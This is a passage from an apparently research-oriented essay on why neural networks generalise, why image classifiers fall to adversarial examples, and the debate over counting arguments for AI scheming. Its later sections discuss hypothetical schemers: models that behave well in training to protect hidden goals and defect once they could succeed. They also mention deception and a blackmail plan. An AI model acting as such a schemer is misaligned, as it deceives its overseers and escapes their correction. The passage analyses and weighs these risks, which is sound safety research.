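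The two sets of probabilities agreed closely across several kinds of network and variants of SGD. Among functions that fit the data, the estimated probability under random weights varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and simple functions with few errors were far more probable. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the relation between weights and functions is the main reason networks generalise, and that the training method makes smaller differences. They could not directly sample enough networks that fit the data, so they estimated the random-weight probabilities with Gaussian processes, which match random networks exactly only at infinite width.

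In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang et al. (2023) sampled real networks by "guess and check", picking random weights until a network labelled every training example correctly. This is practical only with very small training sets. With these, the sampled networks were about as accurate on new data as networks trained with SGD. The result supported the volume hypothesis, that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more volume than those that don't.

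Later experiments gave conflicting results, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) describe in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Peleg and Hein repeated guess and check in 2024 with up to 32 training examples and found that SGD generalised better. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang et al. had set the starting weights and scaled the loss. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular physics on larger training sets and found that the typical low-loss network often generalised at least as well as a trained one. In one of their examples, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

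Pakman and his colleagues suspected that training set size explained the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and trained them on 30, 300 or 600 images in ten classes. Guessing weights at random could never fit 600 images, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. They kept a running estimate of how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, and biased the walk towards combinations with low estimates. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates give their relative volumes.

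SGD's advantage over random networks that fit the training data generally shrank as the training set grew, across three network designs and two image collections. This is consistent with the formula above: when n is small, e^(−εn)/p can be far above 1, and most of the networks that fit may be bad. The experiments used small networks and at most 600 images, so they only suggest the direction of the effect in larger networks.

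Other work compares the volumes around particular solutions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes experiments on networks trained with extra, wrongly labelled examples. These networks still fitted the original data but generalised poorly, and the regions of good fit around them were much smaller than around normally trained networks. Comparing a few regions doesn't give the total volume of bad solutions, though, because there could be many more of them. Pakman and colleagues note that Scherlis and Belrose (2025) also define volume by low error on the training data, whereas the volume hypothesis depends on error on new data.

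*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) also proves a result against the volume hypothesis in one setting, matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which a network is a product of matrices. Under guess and check, generalisation gets worse as the matrices become wider, eventually falling to chance, but improves as more of them are multiplied together. This is compatible with Madhow and Wang's theorem, because their error bound also grows with width. For a fixed amount of data, the bound guarantees nothing once the network is wide enough.

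Even where random networks that fit the training data match trained ones, the two may have different adversarial examples. Mingard and colleagues treat two networks as the same function if they give the same answers on the test images, and the guess-and-check and random-walk experiments compare test accuracy. Networks that agree on every test image can differ on slightly altered copies. A weight-volume argument about goals would face the same problem, since systems that behave identically in every test could have different goals.

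## Why trained image classifiers are still vulnerable

The measurements on photographs suggest that classifiers could be much more robust than any trained so far. If so, the vulnerability of real networks must come at least partly from how they learn. Attacks get easier as pictures get larger, but high dimension itself may not be the cause, because a theorem about enlarged images of digits shows that extra pixels need not make a classifier easier to fool.

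### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. At b = 2, a digit grows from 784 pixels to 3,136 without gaining any information. Changing every pixel by a given amount moves the enlarged image b times as far as the original in the Euclidean norm, because the sum of squared changes has b² times as many terms.

They proved that the fundamental limit grows by exactly this factor, b. Suppose that, for every classifier of the original digits, at least a share p of a class has an adversarial example within distance ε. Then, for every classifier of the enlarged digits, at least the same share has one within bε. The converse also holds, so the limit per pixel is the same at every size.

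A classifier of large digits can average each b × b block of pixels and pass the result to a classifier of small digits. Averaging reduces the Euclidean length of any change to the image by a factor of at least b, so the combined classifier is as robust per pixel as the small one.

Ordinary training did not find such classifiers. Networks trained this way on enlarged digits were far easier to fool than networks trained on the originals. With adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, the distance an image had to be moved to fool the network grew as the theorem predicts, doubling from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels and again to 112 × 112. Shafahi and colleagues therefore attribute the effect of size on ordinary networks to the "weakness of the training process". They also suspect that the adversarially trained networks were close to the fundamental limit. The doubling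 is weak evidence for that, since any training method that worked equally well at every size would produce it.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have almost the same dimension. CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so the number of dimensions can't explain the difference. They suggest that photographs are more spread out than digits, which would lower their peak density and tighten the limit. Later measurements of localization make this explanation less convincing, because the photographs measured so far are much too dense for the cube theorem to give a meaningful limit for small attacks.

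### Photographs at several resolutions

A photograph at higher resolution contains new detail, unlike an enlarged digit. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three image collections at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, using four network designs and four approaches to defence, including no defence and adversarial training. For each network, they found the mean squared change per number in the image that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

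The table gives three of their results, in millionths. CLIP is a network trained to match images with text, and ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network.

| Network and images | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, vegetable seeds | 1.74 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50, food | 13.5 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, food | 316 | 149 | 87 | 57 |

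For CLIP, as the image grew, the typical change to a pixel value fell from about a third of one brightness level (out of 255) to about a tenth. The total Euclidean length of the change rose from about 0.15 to 0.29. If CLIP had stayed equally robust per pixel, the length would have reached about 0.9. In the theorems about random weights, the length stays roughly constant as the image grows, so CLIP falls between constant robustness per pixel and constant total length.

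Part of the trend for CLIP may come from resizing. The researchers resized every picture to 224 × 224 before giving it to CLIP's image encoder, so the encoder's input size never changed. A 64 × 64 picture stays blurry when enlarged, which limits an attacker to smooth changes, whereas a larger picture also lets the attacker alter fine detail. The other designs received pictures at their original resolution and showed the same general trend.

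The averaging argument also works for photographs. A classifier of 400 × 400 pictures could shrink them to 64 × 64 by averaging and apply a network trained at that size. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the combined classifier would be about as robust per pixel as the small network. In the last row of the table, the small network withstood changes more than five times as large, by this measure, as the network trained directly on large pictures. (The researchers shrank their pictures by interpolation, so the match would only be approximate.)

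The images therefore do not explain why classifiers become less robust per pixel as resolution rises. The cause must be the training, the network design, or both. Adversarial training removed the effect for the digits but not for the photographs, and the study does not establish how much of the effect in photographs is due to the networks' design.

Shrinking pictures typically makes networks less accurate on images that no attacker has altered. Fine detail helps a network classify photographs, but it may also give an attacker more to exploit.

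### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that networks are vulnerable because they assign far too many images to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to it:

{x in the cube : p(c | x) > 0.9},

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to c.

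To sample this set, they start from a noise image whose numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the network's confidence in the class, keeping every number between 0 and 1, and stop once the confidence passes 90%. They then measure how widely the resulting images vary, using up to a million samples. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

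(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),

where the λ's are the variances of the samples along their main directions of variation. The ratio is n if the samples vary equally in all n directions, and 1 if they vary in only one.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

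CLIP gave a similar result with larger images. The ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and it was no different for a string of random letters. Samples for both kinds of text looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with vulnerability. They replace the manifold with an ellipsoid that extends in d of the n directions and has a random centre. The average squared distance from a random point in the cube to this ellipsoid is about

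(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, since two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. The second is what remains in the other directions after subtracting the radius. In their simulation with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

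The ellipsoid's size matters as much as its dimension. The model uses radii between 6 and 30 so that the full ellipsoid has about the same volume as the estimate for the network's manifold. With R = 1, the formula gives a squared distance of about 470 even in full dimension, only slightly less than the 512 between two random points. Even a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, roughly four times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 permits. The model shows how a larger manifold could bring a class closer, but it doesn't predict how small real attacks are.

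The researchers then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, which is still far above the 10 or so for photographs. Noise images also had to move farther to reach the manifolds with lower ratios. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the classes with the lowest ratios were recognisable as deer, dogs and horses. Networks for larger photographs showed the same correlations.

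### Whether the measured dimension is a cause

The sampling method begins with images that already vary equally in every direction. A million untouched noise images would have a participation ratio of about

3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063,

almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues report for the ordinary network's manifold.

Other measurements also suggest that the samples are little more than the starting noise. Their variances cluster near 0.1, close to the variance of uniform noise (1/12, or about 0.083), and they have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. For ordinary networks, then, a high participation ratio mostly reflects the vulnerability that the dimension was supposed to explain, which is that a small change can make the network confidently assign almost any noise image to any class.

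A network's confidence changes continuously, so if it is above 90% for one image, it is also above 90% for every image close enough to that one. Any nonempty perceptual manifold therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense, however robust the network is. The participation ratio measures how widely the sampled images are spread, which depends on the starting points as well as the manifold.

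A high ratio doesn't show that the set is large either. A very thin flat slice through the middle of the cube fills almost none of the cube, but its ratio would still be above 3,060, because moving each noise image to the nearest point of the slice would remove the variation in only one direction. Networks may accept exponentially many more images than people do, but showing this would require measuring volume.

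The same objection partly applies to the correlation across the 18 networks. If noise must be changed a lot before a network assigns it to a class, the samples keep less of the original noise, and this alone can lower their ratio.

For the most robust networks, different noise images move towards similar pictures, some of which people can recognise. This finding is separate from the long distances, since the images could have moved just as far and ended up as varied as they started. The researchers also repeated the distance measurements starting from photographs and found slightly shorter distances that closely tracked those from noise.

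A network can be somewhat robust without having a low ratio. One network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,016, depending on the class. Starting the search from images that vary in only a few directions would help show how much of the ratio comes from the manifold and how much from the noise.

### Patterns that are predictive but fragile

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a different explanation. It argues that image collections contain patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. These are called non-robust, or fragile, features. Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network uses fragile features along with everything else that helps.

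A pattern can be both predictive and fragile. Suppose each of 3,072 numbers averages 0.05 in one class and -0.05 in the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. A single number identifies the class 52% of the time, while their sum identifies it 99.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.1 in the wrong direction reduces the sum's accuracy to 0.3%. The shift would not affect someone who relied on a single clearly visible feature.

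Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A fragile feature is useful but not robust.

Their main experiment tests whether attacks on networks change features of this kind:

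1. Train an ordinary network on a collection of images.
2. Pick a wrong label for each training image, and alter the image slightly until the network gives that label.
3. Train a second network from scratch on the altered images with the wrong labels.
4. Test the second network on unaltered images with their true labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, who might see, for example, a cat labelled "dog". Yet the second network classified unaltered images well above chance. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network could not have learned from them to recognise dogs in unaltered images.

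In one version of the experiment, the wrong labels are random, so the visible content doesn't help predict the label. In the other, every class receives the label of the next class. The visible content then predicts the wrong label, and a network that relied on it would get nearly every test image wrong.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, building a training set whose images kept mainly the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some robustness, and they conclude that vulnerability depends on both the data and the training method. But the effect can be small. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this test and got 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, against 61.6% with adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained fragile features.

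### The debate over the relabelling experiment

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out a weakness in the version with random labels. An attack that pushes a picture towards "dog" may add faint traces of robust features, and the second network could learn from them. He calculated that such traces could account for an accuracy of at least 23.5%, out of the second network's 88%. The version with shifted labels avoids this problem, because the robust features there point strongly to the wrong class.

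*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran looked for image changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same data. These changes fooled the chosen network almost every time. When measured in the max norm, they caused the same mistake in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack.

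He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The middle column shows how often the second network gave the true label, and the last column shows how often it gave the shifted label that matched the visible content in training.

| Attack | True label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, max norm | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Standard, Euclidean | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, max norm | 2.5% | 75.9% |
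| Nakkiran's, Euclidean | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Guessing at random would give 10% accuracy, so networks can learn from the changes that standard attacks make to images, but not from the changes that Nakkiran's attack makes. Even with standard attacks, the visible content of the images sometimes had a larger effect than the changes. Nakkiran quotes an accuracy of 43.7% on the true labels for the original experiment, which limited the attack to smaller changes.

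He also built a task without fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule resists very large changes, and a network stopped early in training is also robust. But overfitting made the network vulnerable. When it trained until it fitted nearly all the wrong labels too, a tiny change altered its answer on almost every test image.

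Nakkiran's remaining objection is that every collection of images has fragile features under this definition, so having them is not a special property of the data. For any robust feature, someone could construct a fragile one that gives the same values on all real images and different values elsewhere. The relabelling experiment doesn't depend on the definition, because it tests directly whether a network can learn from the alterations.

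In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that adversarial examples can also be bugs, and count those caused by concentration of measure among them. They maintain only that fixing every bug would not be enough, because networks would still rely on fragile features.

They also answer the suggestion that the second network merely copies the first. They agree that it picks up the first network's features, but point out that features useless on real images would not make it accurate on them. The experiment also worked when the two networks had different designs, which rules out a direct copy of the weights.

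### Later tests

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind of adversarial example is. For every network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. If an alteration also changed these four networks' answers, they took this as a sign that it had changed a feature of the data, and if it barely affected them, they counted it as a bug.

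With very small perturbation budgets, many of the successful attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks exploited bugs, but with larger budgets most of them changed features. Adversarial training protected networks against attacks that exploit bugs and raised the budget needed to change features to about 32/255.

When the researchers slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured the altered pictures, standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while adversarial examples designed not to fool other networks went back to the original label 86% of the time.

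Networks of the same design could share a quirk unrelated to the data, which weakens the measure. The relabelling experiment is a better test in this respect because it checks the second network on real images.

The experiments in *Distill* mainly used everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the random-label version on five collections of medical images, and its title states the result.

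*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how generally useful these features are by testing them under several ways of training a network. According to a summary in *Natural Jammers* (2026), they are shortcuts that help only when a network learns from labelled examples. *Natural Jammers* also presents unaltered test images that robust networks classify more accurately than ordinary ones do, which suggests that fragile features can cause errors even without an attacker.

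### Superposition

A feature may also be fragile because of how a network stores it. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. But in high dimensions, many more directions are nearly at right angles, so the layer can represent far more than n features if their directions overlap somewhat. Researchers call this superposition.

The overlap makes features interfere with one another. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network reads the strength of feature j as

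aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. An ordinary image activates few features, so the sum is small. An attacker can activate many unrelated features slightly, each in whichever direction helps, until the total changes the network's answer.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

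For a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robust networks use less superposition, and they had to do so indirectly. They measured how accurately a limited number of features could reconstruct the network's internal activity. As they expected, the reconstruction was more accurate for more robust networks. They think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they can't measure how much of the vulnerability it causes in real networks.

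In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built an artificial task in which they could calculate the true class after any change to the input. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and they closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features.

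They then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers. An attack that changes a classification from truck to car also changes the network's scores for unrelated classes such as horse and ship. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16, although attacks still succeeded.

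A network can therefore be vulnerable even if its classes don't overlap in the final layer. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. The two-dimensional network also classified only 59% of unaltered pictures correctly. Overlaps in earlier layers could still contribute to vulnerability in ordinary networks, but this experiment didn't measure them.

Superposition is compatible with the relabelling result. In the artificial task, attacks carried over from one network to another 5% of the time when the inputs varied independently, and 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data led every network to arrange its features in the same way. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks activate combinations of features that are useful in themselves, which would let a second network learn from the altered images. On this view, the data determine which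 features a network learns and influence how they overlap, and the overlaps determine which features an attacker can exploit.

### Errors that follow the data

The concentration theorems use only the size of the error set, so they hold even if the errors in it are completely arbitrary. But if networks rely on fragile features, many errors are not arbitrary. An altered image of a cat, for example, would be labeled "dog" because it now contains a pattern that occurs more often in pictures of dogs.

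This helps to explain why separately trained networks make the same mistakes. In Nakkiran's tests, standard attacks with a Euclidean budget made a newly trained network give the attacker's chosen label 82.5% of the time. The size of the networks' error sets gives no reason to expect shared mistakes, since two sets of the same size need not overlap. The bugs that Nakkiran and Crawford and colleagues found are closer to arbitrary errors, because they usually affect only one network.

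Fragile features may also explain why training doesn't produce harmless error sets, such as one containing only the brightest pictures, even though such sets seem compatible with the data. To make errors only on the brightest pictures and none near other pictures, a network would have to ignore every fragile pattern, including those that improve its accuracy, and ordinary training doesn't reward that.

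## The counting argument about AI goals and the objections to it

Researchers can find an image classifier's errors by showing it new pictures, but they can't check a model's goals as directly, because a model that schemes gives the same answers in training as one that doesn't. The counting argument is an attempt to judge those goals indirectly, by comparing how many goals of each kind would lead to those answers.

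### The strict and hazy versions

The strict version of the counting argument in *Scheming AIs* gives equal weight to every goal that would score well in training. For example, if a million of these goals led to scheming and a hundred didn't, training would have a 99.99% chance of producing a schemer. The argument assumes that scheming would work as a strategy, for example because behaving well in training prevents the model's goal from being changed.

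The hazy version drops the equal weights. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so scheming deserves a substantial probability unless there is some reason to think training avoids them all. Carlsmith finds this version more convincing than the strict one. He also thinks some form of the counting argument underlies most other arguments he knows of for expecting scheming.

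### The overfitting objection

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answer with a parallel argument about overfitting in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network overfits when it fits its training data but fails on new data. Their example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992 problems. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets even half of the other problems right. If all these functions were equally likely, a network would almost never learn to add, but networks trained on this task do generalise.

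Neural networks can represent functions that fit their training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope show this with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of data. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. An ordinary network scored 98.5%, although its weights were close to theirs.

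The parallel is a strong objection to the strict version, because it shows that training can fail to produce the most common kind of function, even when that kind is an overwhelming majority. It is weaker evidence that training avoids schemers, because an overfitted network gives wrong answers on new test data, whereas a schemer would keep giving right ones for as long as that served its goal. Carlsmith argues similarly, in a comment on the essay, that a schemer pursues the same goal during and after training, so a tendency towards networks that behave consistently doesn't obviously exclude it.

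Overfitting was also a real problem that people worked to solve. Ebenezer Dukakis, another commenter on the essay, suspects that modern networks generalise because of years of research on regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting). Early networks may have overfitted by default, and the first networks capable of scheming might likewise scheme by default until researchers learn to prevent it.

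Another commenter described this as a selection effect. People use SGD because it generalises well, so generalisation may be an unusual case in which a counting argument fails. Belrose answered that developers will probably train future systems with some variant of SGD too. She added that nobody can assume equal weights without explaining what mechanism would produce them. Her answer doesn't fully meet the objection, because a method chosen for its accuracy on new data need not be good at avoiding schemers.

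Regularisation is unlikely to fully explain why networks generalise, because in some small experiments networks with randomly guessed weights did about as well as trained ones. But engineers could use test data to see which techniques reduced overfitting, whereas ordinary tests would not reveal a schemer.

### Functions, programs and weights

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, commented that Belrose and Pope's essay makes a basic mathematical mistake by counting functions instead of the programs that compute them. Many programs compute the same function, and simple functions have far more programs than complicated ones. A count over programs therefore predicts that networks generalise, and the failure of a count over functions is no evidence against counting programs.

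The addition task shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a program is a file of 100,000 bits. Storing the answers to the 992 training problems takes about 14,200 bits and leaves 85,800 free. A general rule for addition might take 1,000 bits and leave 99,000 free. Even if the free bits in a file that stores the answers determine its answers to all the other problems, so that it can overfit in every possible way, there are only 2^85,800 such files, compared with 2^99,000 that contain the general rule.

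The same method of counting may favour bad goals. In a later review of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one commenter imagines a program that contains the words "the goal is", followed by whatever bits are in memory. This program is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and almost all possible values of those bits give some other goal. On this view, the counting argument is equivalent to the argument that schemers are more likely because their goals can be simpler. The commenter accepts that deception takes extra computation, so a measure that penalised running time would count somewhat against schemers.

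Carlsmith treats the simplicity argument separately and complains that discussions of it are often vague about what "simplicity" means. He considers it weak, mainly because he expects the extra reasoning that scheming requires to matter more than any advantage of a simpler goal.

Belrose replied to Hubinger that deep learning adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. Hubinger answered that he could easily restrict the count to algorithms of one size. He doesn't claim to have proved that deception is likely, and he expects experiments to do more than theory to settle the question.

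Belrose does accept one measure, the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting weights. Because that distribution is a known part of the training process, using it requires no principle of indifference, and she wouldn't call the result a counting argument. Whether more of those weights lead to scheming than to honest behaviour is an empirical question, and she thinks the answer could easily be no.

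Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, made a related criticism in March 2024. He agrees with Hubinger that counting functions is a mistake, but he doubts that anyone has made a valid argument by counting weights instead. Such an argument would have to estimate how much of the space of possible weights leads to scheming, and Hubinger agrees that nobody understands that space well enough to do this.

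Turner argues that counting gives practically no reason to expect scheming from a model that developers train to predict text and then adjust lightly with human feedback. His argument does not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Carlsmith's estimate of about 25% applies to goal-directed models trained on long real-world tasks, so the two are partly discussing different systems.

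### Why "more" needs a measure

Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference, the rule of giving possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to think one is more likely than another. A die lands on each face a sixth of the time only because people built it to do so. If every orientation were equally likely, dice would usually land tilted on an edge or a corner. The principle also allows anyone to give any event a probability of 50% by dividing the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

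Bertrand's paradox, which they mention in a footnote, is the classic example of this problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle. A chord is a straight line joining two points on the circle. What is the probability that a random chord is longer than a side of the triangle?

There are at least three reasonable ways to draw a random chord:

- Join two random points on the circle. If one point is at a corner of the triangle, the chord is long enough only if the other lands on the third of the circle between the opposite corners, so the probability is 1/3.
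- Pick a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at right angles. The chord is long enough if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is long enough if the point is less than 1/2 from the centre. That region has a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

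There are infinitely many long chords and infinitely many short ones, so "more" means nothing here until someone chooses a measure. Each method gives chords a different measure, and nothing in the question favours one over the others. Likewise, the proportion of schemers can depend on whether it is measured over a list of goals, a list of programs or a space of weights.

But some conclusions hold under all three methods. This table gives the probability that a chord passes within a distance d of the centre. A chord is longer than the triangle's side exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre.

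| Method | Within d | Within 1/2 | Within 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points on the circle | (2/π) arcsin d | 1/3 | 0.064% |
| Point on a radius | d | 1/2 | 0.1% |
| Midpoint | d² | 1/4 | 0.0001% |

Chords that almost pass through the centre are rare whichever method one uses, but they would be common if the person drawing them aimed at the centre.

### Whether friendly goals are rare under any reasonable measure

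An online discussion in May 2026 began with a post that used Bertrand's paradox against counting arguments about AI. According to the post, such arguments replace complicated future minds with a simpler space, such as a list of goals, and this can distort proportions as badly as a map that shows Greenland almost as large as Africa.

One participant replied that this only moves the problem up a level, because very few of the spaces one could choose have a large share of minds that value human happiness. The participant gave the example of every possible setting of the weights in an enormous language model. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. Friendly systems would be common only under a measure with a lot of very specific information built into it.

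The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. Yet evolution produced legs readily because they were useful. To know whether friendliness is similar, one would have to study the process that selects the weights.

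The two sides ended up closer than their opening positions suggest. The author accepted that counting arguments give some evidence, but weaker evidence the less they reflect how developers actually train systems. The other participant guessed, for illustration, that a random superintelligence has less than one chance in 10^9,000 of being friendly, that starting from a model trained on human text raises this to about 20%, and that further training raises it to perhaps 50%. If these guesses are roughly right, the original count is almost useless for estimating the final probability.

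In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments for inevitable AI doom with creationist arguments that a working protein is too improbable to arise by chance. Mutations are random, but natural selection keeps the useful ones, and new proteins usually come from modifying old ones. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike. Developers also start from human data and earlier AI systems, so they don't pick minds at random. Gyges concludes that careless developers could still cause a disaster, but that the number of possible minds doesn't make one inevitable.

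The comparison works better for abilities than for goals. Natural selection can favour a protein because it affects survival, and training can favour an ability because it affects the score. If a schemer and an honest model get the same score, training on that score favours neither. Which one training produces then depends on other features of the process, such as the human data or the starting weights, and Gyges may be right that these favour human-like goals.

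### Whether the hazy version survives

In his comment on the essay, Carlsmith defends the hazy version with an example. Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. He presumably didn't choose at random, but someone who knows nothing about his tastes should still think there is a substantial probability that he ate at a Chinese restaurant.

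Carlsmith compares overfitting to a different choice by Bob, who went golfing in a city with 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses. Counting would have given the wrong answer there, but Carlsmith doesn't think this should change the estimate for restaurants much. He accepts that his reasoning would also have given overfitting a substantial probability, and considers that reasonable for anyone who had not yet seen the evidence.

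The restaurant example may be persuasive partly because it includes information that the argument about goals lacks. Restaurants need customers, so people in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants probably eat Chinese food often. Carlsmith's other example doesn't include a clue like this. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it seems sensible to spread suspicion widely, even though no random process picked the culprit. But restaurants and residents are both separate things with one obvious way to count them, and goals are not.

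Belrose and Pope think the hazy version fails for the same reason as the strict one. Many researchers once felt there were lots of ways for a large network to overfit, and they turned out to be wrong. Matthew Barnett, who agrees that both versions are weak, objected in the comments that weak evidence is still evidence. Belrose replied that a negligible amount can fairly be called "no evidence".

The essay ends by estimating the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Even a complete refutation of the counting argument wouldn't justify a figure that low, because scheming could arise in other ways. Barnett considers it more plausible that developers will reward scheming by mistake, through flaws in the data or in how they score a model's behaviour. Carlsmith adds that the essay leaves out arguments based on the path that training takes. For example, a model might acquire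 an unintended goal early on and only later start to scheme for it.

A low estimate therefore needs evidence that training actively selects against schemers. Belrose and Pope offer some, mainly that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer has to do the opposite, switching from good behaviour to bad when a subtle cue shows that it could succeed. Carlsmith says that this kind of evidence interests him more than the philosophical merits of counting, and that good evidence of this kind could quickly outweigh a count.

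The review of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When they moved the coin to random places in just a couple of percent of the training games, the agent learned the intended goal, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted the new games.

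The experiment shows that training can find the intended goal even when there are a huge number of unwanted ones. But another commenter pointed out that this agent was far too simple to scheme. If a model understands that it is in training, good behaviour can serve almost any goal it has, so moving the coin would no longer separate the intended goal from the others.

### Whether networks have separate goals

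Someone who wants to apply the principle of indifference to goals but not to functions could appeal to the philosopher Michael Huemer, who restricts the principle to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. Suppose a model has a "goal slot" whose content determines its behaviour, alongside general machinery for achieving whatever is in the slot. Goals would then be more fundamental than behaviour. Huemer's rule would permit assigning equal probability to each goal but not to each function, so the parallel with overfitting would no longer hold.

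Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a slot. Machinery that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for the current task, and networks usually do better when every part adapts to that task. They think a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people later describe some patterns of behaviour as goals. If so, asking what the training data teach a model to do should come before counting possible goals.

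Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do help explain human behavior. Someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and know the ticket will get them there. If AI systems plan this way, their goals are real enough to raise the question of scheming, whether or not those goals are stored in a separate component. Barnett made a similar objection, and Belrose answered that she and Pope don't deny that goals describe some AI systems well. Their argument about goals matters only to people who still accept some form of the principle of indifference.

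### Adversarial examples in the dispute

In these exchanges, neither side cites the theorems about adversarial examples or concentration of measure. The essay mentions adversarial examples once, as a reason to doubt that a system with an explicit internal objective would scheme. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier scores as least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that generating ever more plans would turn up adversarial examples for the classifier, such as a plan in which staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect a plan to blackmail the hospital, because it would have no special tendency to get an extreme score.

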